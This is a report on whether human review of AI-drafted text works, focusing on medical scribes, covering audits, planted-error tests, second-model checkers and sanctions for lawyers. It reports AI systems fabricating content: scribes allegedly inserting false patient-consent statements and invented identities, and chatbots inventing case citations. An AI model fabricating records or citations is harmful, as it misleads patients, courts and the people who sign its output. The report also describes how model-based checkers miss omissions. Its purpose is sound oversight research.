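A recording could settle what Lee told Cole, but the clinic may have deleted it long before she sues. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of an article by Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan, reports that most American hospitals, and perhaps all, delete scribe transcripts once the note is final, mainly because they fear malpractice suits. The evidence comes from professional conversations, not a survey, because hospitals have not published their policies.

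UCLA Health keeps the audio and transcript of a visit for 14 days, and Microsoft stores files from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90 days, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*. Patel read Lee's note three weeks after the visit, when the recording would already have been deleted under UCLA's policy.

In *Always On*, Byrne (2025), a risk manager at the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, sees little reason to keep the audio recording of a visit once an accurate note is in the record. Byrne says a stored recording would "undoubtedly be discoverable", so a patient's lawyers could demand it during a lawsuit. Even a small difference between the recording and the note could suggest that the doctor never read the draft properly. But the recording may be the only way to find out whether the note is accurate.

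Courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence (spoliation). Byrne advises clinics to adopt a clear deletion policy and follow it consistently, which should help them answer an accusation of spoliation. But a clinic that has reason to expect a lawsuit generally has to stop deleting relevant material. If Cole had complained ten days after her visit, the clinic should have kept the recording, whatever its usual policy.

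Deleting the recording can hurt the doctor as well as the patient. Hippo Education's *Medical Malpractice and AI Scribing Apps* notes that a recording could prove a clinician discussed something the patient later forgot. It could also protect Lee if the scribe had left out a warning that Lee gave. Without a recording, the signed note may be the best evidence of the visit, even if it is wrong. Cole would have to persuade a jury that Lee told her to stop a drug when the official record shows the opposite, and Lee might no longer remember.

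Patients may also struggle to get a recording that still exists. Gail Raphael, a patient in Washington State, asked for the audio of a telehealth visit at which her doctor withdrew from her care. On 7 August 2026 a judge ruled that the recording served an "administrative purpose" and was exempt from the state's law on access to medical records, as Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. UCSF Health in California also refuses to give patients copies, saying that recordings are not part of the official medical record.

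Medical associations had argued in the Raphael case that scribe recordings should be protected from discovery in lawsuits too. The ruling settled only whether she could get the recording through a records request, and a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. But it means patients may have to sue before they can hear a recording, even though they need to hear it to know whether they have grounds to sue.

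### Lawsuits so far

Healthcare Dive reports that no public malpractice case has been tied to an AI scribe. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, told the outlet that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because cases take time to get through the courts. Some may also settle privately. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that scribes are safe.

Patients have instead sued over the recordings. Jose Saucedo brought a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it used a scribe called Abridge to record visits without consent. De Marco (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that Saucedo discovered the recording by reading the notes from a July 2025 appointment. The complaint alleges that Abridge added statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented",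 even when this had not happened.

The case is mainly about privacy, but the alleged false statements are also a sign-off problem. A clinician knows whether they asked the patient for permission, so the error would be easy to catch. If the allegation is true and clinicians signed many such notes, that suggests they did not read the standard sentences or considered them a formality. Sharp declined to comment on the case, and no court seems to have ruled on the claims by early December 2026.

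The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California's privacy law allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of loss, so the potential total is very large. A malpractice claim needs an injured patient and expert witnesses, which may help explain why privacy cases came first.

Similar suits have followed. Patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in April 2026, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. O'Brien's *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (2026) describes another suit in Pennsylvania. Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* reports that a parent also sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, alleging that Abridge used recordings to improve its products. The hospital strongly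 disputes the allegations.

In August 2026, a public body that investigates patient safety in England began an inquiry into AI scribes in hospitals. Mills & Reeve says the inquiry will examine whether the scribes have contributed to harm and how people understand accountability for their safety, with a report due in summer 2027.

### How jurors might judge the doctor

Experiments with mock jurors offer some clues about a future trial, though the AI in them gives medical advice rather than drafting notes. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published a study of 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four versions of a story in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor followed or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged the doctor less harshly for following advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice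 to give unusual care gave the doctor no similar protection.

In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
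| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist's mistake looked worse when an AI had been right, but only a little better when the AI had made the same mistake. Blaming an AI scribe may therefore do little to help a doctor in front of a jury.

Lee's position is different, because the scribe made the error and Lee failed to correct it. The closest match to the last row would be a scribe that warned Lee that "Continue tacrolimus" conflicted with the conversation. If Lee dismissed the warning and signed, a jury might be particularly unforgiving. A system that raises too many false alarms could therefore leave doctors worse off in court, since they would get used to dismissing warnings and the software might record each dismissal.

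Real jurors also hear from experts and discuss the case together, while these participants read a short description. At trial, Lee's lawyers could present the clinic's appointment schedule and ask the jury how much care anyone could have taken in 45 seconds.

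## Measures meant to make sign-off a real check

An employer can test whether its reviewers catch errors, and change their work if they don't, before anybody is hurt. A jury decides whether a doctor had enough time to read a note only after the harm has happened. Hospitals and publishers have several ways to test reviewers and change their work, though researchers have tried few of them on people who review AI drafts.

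### Random audits after sign-off

In a random audit, someone picks signed documents by chance and compares each one with its source. If a share p of the documents contain an error, the chance that a sample of n documents contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the auditor needs a sample large enough that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If 5% of signed documents have an error, the auditor has to read 59. If 1% do, it takes 299.

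A clean audit of 59 documents is therefore decent evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but little evidence that it is below 1%, because more than half of such audits would find nothing at a true rate of 1%. If three of the 59 documents have errors, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%, so an audit of this size would often fail to show whether a round of layoffs had raised the error rate.

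Auditors miss errors too, and one who catches only half of them needs to check 119 documents instead of 59. Half is a realistic figure for omissions, since the clinicians in Bedi's experiment found about half of them while spending 11.4 minutes on each summary. At that speed, 119 documents take about 23 hours. A hospital could do this every month for the whole organisation, but not for each of 500 doctors.

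AI can do some of the searching for errors. Fox and colleagues used models to audit three scribes, then showed an outside clinician 12 of the errors the models had confirmed. The clinician agreed that all 12 were errors. But the audit's error rate depended heavily on the models' instructions, so a hospital has to write down what counts as an error before it starts and use the same definition in every audit.

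Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, built one of the best-documented quality processes for an AI scribe. More than 1,000 doctors tried the software in a 10-week pilot in early 2024, covering 63,000 patient visits. As Greene describes in *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, the doctors could rate each draft from one to five stars, and two members of the quality team read more than 3,600 of their comments. Doctors rated drafts from 14% of the visits, giving 78% of those drafts four or five stars and 7% one or two. The team also received 1,252 longer questionnaires, in which thoroughness scored lowest. It passed complaints to the vendor, which quickly made improvements.

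Having doctors rate the drafts they sign is a good way to find out what annoys them and to fix common faults early. It can't show how many errors they missed, because a doctor who overlooked a missing allergy would have had no reason to mark the draft down, and nobody rated the drafts from 86% of visits. Kaiser Permanente doesn't keep the audio, so an auditor would have to compare signed notes with the recordings before the recordings are deleted.

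Audits are also easy to weaken. A department can announce them in advance, let colleagues audit each other, or leave out the long and complicated visits. If people lose bonuses over bad results, a friendly auditor may classify a wrong dose as a "documentation preference" instead of an error. Having an outsider draw the sample without warning avoids most of these problems but costs more.

### Planted errors

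An audit measures how many errors remain after sign-off. An employer can measure how many the reviewers catch by planting some errors in the drafts and counting how many they correct. Suppose a newsroom plants 40 errors over three months and its editors fix 28 of them, a detection rate of 70%. If the editors also fixed 140 real errors in that time, the drafts probably contained about 200, and the editors missed about 60.

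That estimate is rough because, with only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 55% to 82%, which would mean that between 30 and 115 real errors went undetected. The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones.

Airports have used this method for years. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

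The 88% may overstate the screeners' performance. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 of them to rate 600 of the images, and about a third looked unrealistic in some way. Some guns seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put them. The problem was far more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of bags (8%).

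Undercover testers have had very different results. In 2015 they got weapons or fake explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to Fortune (2015). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the testers could also hide things on their bodies and their job was to get past security. But the gap is a reason not to treat the detection rate for planted errors as the rate for all errors.

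Organisations that run their own tests can also overrate themselves. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, covertly tested its staff and later concluded that the pass rates were probably too high. Some airports had also failed to submit their results for the projected images. A hospital that tests its staff with planted errors has the same incentive to make those errors easy to catch.

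Planted errors may improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for rare target letters among similar ones. They detected more of the rare targets when they were also given displays that always contained a target and were shown afterwards where it was. In the eye-tracking version, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

However, the benefit depended on which letter the experimenters planted. When students searched for both T and O but the extra displays only ever contained one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, rather than inspecting more of the display. If doctors behave the same way, a clinic that plants only wrong doses will make them better at spotting wrong doses but no better at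 noticing a missing allergy.

The main danger of planting errors in drafts is that one will stay in the final version. Most doctors in Biro's simulation missed each faulty draft, so a clinic that planted errors in live notes would need software that removed them as soon as the doctor clicked "sign", before anyone else could read the note. A newsroom would need the same safeguard. Testing on copies of old drafts is safer, but then people know they are taking a test.

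### A second model as the checker

A second model can read every draft, which no auditor can. But Fox and colleagues found that such checkers detect added or altered facts much better than omitted ones (see the earlier section on detection rates).

Two of the eight basic designs seemed to catch more omissions than the others, flagging 40% to 42% of the notes that had one, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. A flag from either design therefore gave the doctor almost no evidence that something was missing.

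Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the vague question with specific ones. In their multi-step method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, grades how serious it would be to lose each one, and then checks whether the note includes each one. It flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The other method puts similar instructions into a single prompt and gives the model more room to reason. To find out what made the difference, the team gave an ordinary checker the list of facts but still asked it for one overall score. That produced about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate answer for each fact.

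| | Step-by-step method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per note | $0.45 | About $0.05 |
| What the doctor sees | The missing fact | A score |
| Test notes with an omission, flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete test notes, wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Commercial scribes' notes with an omission, flagged | 51.7% | 85.1% |
| Commercial scribes' other notes, flagged | 22.4% | 44.2% |

The last two rows show the results for both methods, with the same settings, on notes written by commercial scribes. These notes were less complete throughout than the test notes, so both methods raised far more flags. Some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct, because the team treated a note as clean if its own strict review had confirmed no error in it. Once its threshold was reset, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others.

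Suppose a clinic ran that version on 1,000 notes, of which 180 had an omission, the same share as in the Davis pilot. It would flag about 58 of the notes with an omission and 43 of the notes without one. More than half of the flags would be correct, so doctors might keep reading them. But 122 notes with an omission would get no flag, and a doctor could easily take that to mean nothing was left out.

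Both methods miss nearly all omissions when the missing fact also appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, the step-by-step method caught none and the single prompt caught four. The step-by-step method is also poor at catching fabrications, because adding a false sentence doesn't remove any fact from the list. A clinic that used it would need another checker for fabrications.

A checker also depends on the material it checks against. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if documents cited in a text were still in force. With a complete record of replacements, they did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the record had gaps, they caught markedly fewer outdated citations than with no record, and usually didn't mention a problem. Warning them that the record was incomplete helped three of the four models recover most of the loss, but also brought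 back their false alarms. A scribe's transcript can also have gaps, from mumbling or noise, and a checker may well make the same mistake with it.

Adding a second model before the human check, as VG does, is therefore worthwhile, but using it as a reason to shorten that check is risky. Vendors can also make a second model look good by raising its threshold until it rarely flags anything, so the number of flags per 1,000 notes means little without an audit of the unflagged notes.

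### Links from each claim to its source

Careful reviewers spend much of their time looking for the right passage. Software can shorten this search by linking each sentence to its source. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes linking individual phrases, so a doctor could click on "10 mg" and see where in the transcript it came from.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people checked AI answers with one of three aids: the whole source document, a few passages picked out by a search tool, or an explanation written by a model. People worked faster with the passages or the explanations than with the whole document. But those who read the explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at spotting wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the whole document may be better for complicated ones. So it matters that the link leads to the source itself rather than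 to more text from a model.

Source links work as a check only if people open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed participants a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Participants trusted the answers more when citations were included, even random ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on source links.

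The reporter who used the invented Poilievre quotation had a link to the speech too. If an employer required reviewers to open every link before signing, people in a hurry would click through without reading. A better rule might require reviewers to check only quotations, doses and accusations against the source, because each comparison takes a few seconds and errors there do the most harm.

Links can't reveal an omission, because the missing fact has no sentence to attach a link to. To reveal omissions, the software has to highlight parts of the source that the draft doesn't mention. Bedi's software did this, though the clinicians' improvement could have been due to chance.

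### Limits on workload

These tools don't help a reviewer who has no time to use them. The direct remedy is to limit how many drafts one person may sign. In the invented newsroom, four reviewers with six hours each had to check 288 drafts a day. If the newsroom required 15 minutes per draft, they could sign only 96 a day, and escaped errors would fall from 8.4 a day to about 1.1. The newsroom would need eight more reviewers to keep publishing all 288.

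That cost is presumably why the newsroom policies compared earlier contain no such limit. Nobody seems to have published a trial of one for AI drafts. The best evidence that it would help comes from the patent examiners who had less time per application. But more time doesn't guarantee more attention, because someone who must keep a draft open for 15 minutes can spend most of that time answering email. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists an experiment that made people wait before they could answer, and the delay did not eliminate the extra misses caused by rare targets.

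Managers can also get around a limit by merging two stories into one draft, classifying a rewritten article as "formatting", or letting people finish reviews at home in the evening. A limit is harder to evade if it covers both words and hours and if reviewers can refuse extra work, much as some McClatchy contracts let reporters withhold their bylines.

### Sorting drafts by risk

A less demanding option is to spend the available time where errors are most likely or most harmful. The errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed were concentrated in allergies and medication, invented patient identities, and physical examinations recorded in notes of telephone calls. A clinic could ask doctors to check those parts first. A newspaper could do the same with any sentence that accuses a named person of a crime.

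How well this works depends on how accurately the drafts are sorted by risk. Suppose the newsroom's four reviewers spend 15 minutes on each draft in the riskiest fifth of their 288, which leaves two and a half minutes for each of the others. If that fifth contains 60% of the errors, the number that get past review falls from 8.4 a day to 6.4. If the sorting is no better than chance, it rises to 9.4, because the reviewers have taken time from most of the drafts to spend on ones that are no more likely to contain errors.

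American airports adopted a version of this in 2012, before testing it properly. The programme, Managed Inclusion, used dogs, officers trained to watch behaviour, and random selection to send some passengers through faster screening. Grover (2016) told the Senate in *Aviation Security* that the TSA had not tested how well the whole process worked. After critical audits, the agency tightened this programme and a related one, and 20% fewer people received faster screening.

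Sorting drafts by risk also gives people a reason to call a draft low-risk when they want it out quickly. Auditing a random sample of the low-risk drafts is a safeguard, since otherwise nobody will learn what is in them.

### Records of checking and unedited approvals

A record of who checked what helps with the problem of many hands. If the form for a book or article names the one person who checks the quotations against the recordings, that person knows nobody else is doing it. A log of when the reviewer opened the source adds some evidence that they looked at it. Being observed may also help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites another experiment in which people found more targets when they knew a camera was recording them, although rare targets were still harder to find than common ones.

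The record is much less useful if it is just a box marked "I have verified this document", because people soon tick such boxes without reading them. Staff may resent detailed logs as surveillance, and lawyers may demand the logs in court. Some reviewers would also learn to open the source, scroll to the end and close it again.

Employers can also count how often people approve drafts without changing a word. A single unedited approval doesn't show that the reviewer skipped the reading, since most drafts in the Davis pilot needed no correction, but a long run of them is more informative. If about a third of drafts deserve some change, the chance that 20 in a row need none is roughly 1 in 2,200. A doctor with a run like that may have been lucky, may tolerate small errors, or may not be reading the drafts.

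Counting unedited approvals is probably the easiest measure to game, because doctors who know about the count can simply delete an adjective in each note. A run of unedited approvals is therefore better used to decide whose notes to audit than whom to discipline.

### Whether penalties make people check

Courts have punished people for signing unchecked AI text for longer than any other institution has. American lawyers have long been responsible for what they sign, whoever drafted it. They can check whether a case exists before citing it, and leave it out if it doesn't. Personal penalties should therefore be at least as likely to work for lawyers as for anyone else.

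In June 2023 a New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* after lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The story received worldwide coverage, and the programmer Simon Willison hoped it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later he called that hope naive (Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. The database had 1,398 cases in early May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them American. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American cases that involved a lawyer:

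| Year | Cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

Another 885 American cases involved people representing themselves. Many entries in the database end in only a warning, and 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction. In lawyer cases that involved money, the median sum was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

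The people who review lawyers' work have also missed invented cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a Georgia murder appeal, *Payne v. State*, in which both a prosecutor and a judge relied on faulty citations. The state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award cited authorities that did not exist.

The count can't show whether penalties have failed, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI, or how many contain an invented case that no one noticed. If AI-assisted filings had grown from 20,000 in 2024 to 2 million in 2026, to use invented numbers, the cases caught would have fallen from 7 per 10,000 filings to fewer than 2, even though the number caught rose 25-fold. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fakes, which raises the count without any change in how carefully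 lawyers check. The database also doesn't record how many lawyers checked their filings because they had read about *Mata*.

The count does show that penalties haven't stopped the problem, even for an error that takes a minute to detect. One reason may be that lawyers who skip the check often face no consequences. Suppose that checking 20 citations takes an hour worth $300, that 5% of filings contain an invented case, and that courts catch half of those and fine the lawyer $3,000. The expected fine for not checking is $75. Lawyers also risk their reputation and perhaps their licence, but those who think the tool is reliable will discount these risks too. Specialist legal research tools don't remove the risks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found such tools hallucinating at rates of 17% to 33%, and some of the lawyers in the database had used them.

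Penalties can also encourage people to hide mistakes. A Colorado lawyer noticed before a hearing that he had cited invented cases, said nothing to the court, and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, with most of it stayed. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Leniency for people who admit mistakes is a sensible policy for hospitals too, because a doctor who fears for their job has a strong reason not to correct a signed note.

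To learn whether penalties work, researchers would have to check every citation in random samples of filings from before and after a court adopted a stricter rule. Automatically looking up citations when a document is filed may do more good than a rule or a fine, because it would catch nearly every nonexistent case and cost almost nothing. Charlotin has built such a checker, so he has a stake in the idea. Automatic lookup would be less reliable for real cases that a lawyer misquotes or misdescribes, which somebody still needs to read.

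### Green's objection to relying on a human check

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring a human check can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight that the policies require. Second, relying on that oversight anyway gives agencies a false sense of security when they adopt faulty tools, and shifts blame for the resulting harm away from the agency and the vendor. The exemption of simple AI scribes from British medical device rules could have the same effect, since it relies on a clinician to review the output.

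Green wrote mainly about algorithms that inform decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. The official often can't tell whether the algorithm's prediction is right, and may not find out for years. But a reviewer can compare a draft with a recording the same afternoon. The transcriptionists in Zhou's study removed 91% of clinically significant errors, so Green's first claim is too pessimistic for text when reviewers have the source and enough time, though it fits a doctor with 45 seconds per note fairly well.

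*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) accepts that merely having a reviewer can create an illusion of control and make that person a scapegoat. It proposes keeping human oversight, but with clear roles for everyone involved and with organisations testing and monitoring how well it works. It also concedes that regulators would struggle to define testable criteria for "effective oversight". Planting errors in drafts at least gives them a measure, the share that reviewers catch, though the airports show how an organisation can inflate it.

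Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. He doesn't propose removing the human and letting the algorithm run alone. A public hospital could gather the evidence before buying the software by giving its doctors drafts with planted errors, at the workload it intends to impose. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. A privately owned newspaper has no public body to ask for approval, but it could publish the share of planted errors its editors caught in its own test and the number of drafts each editor had to check.
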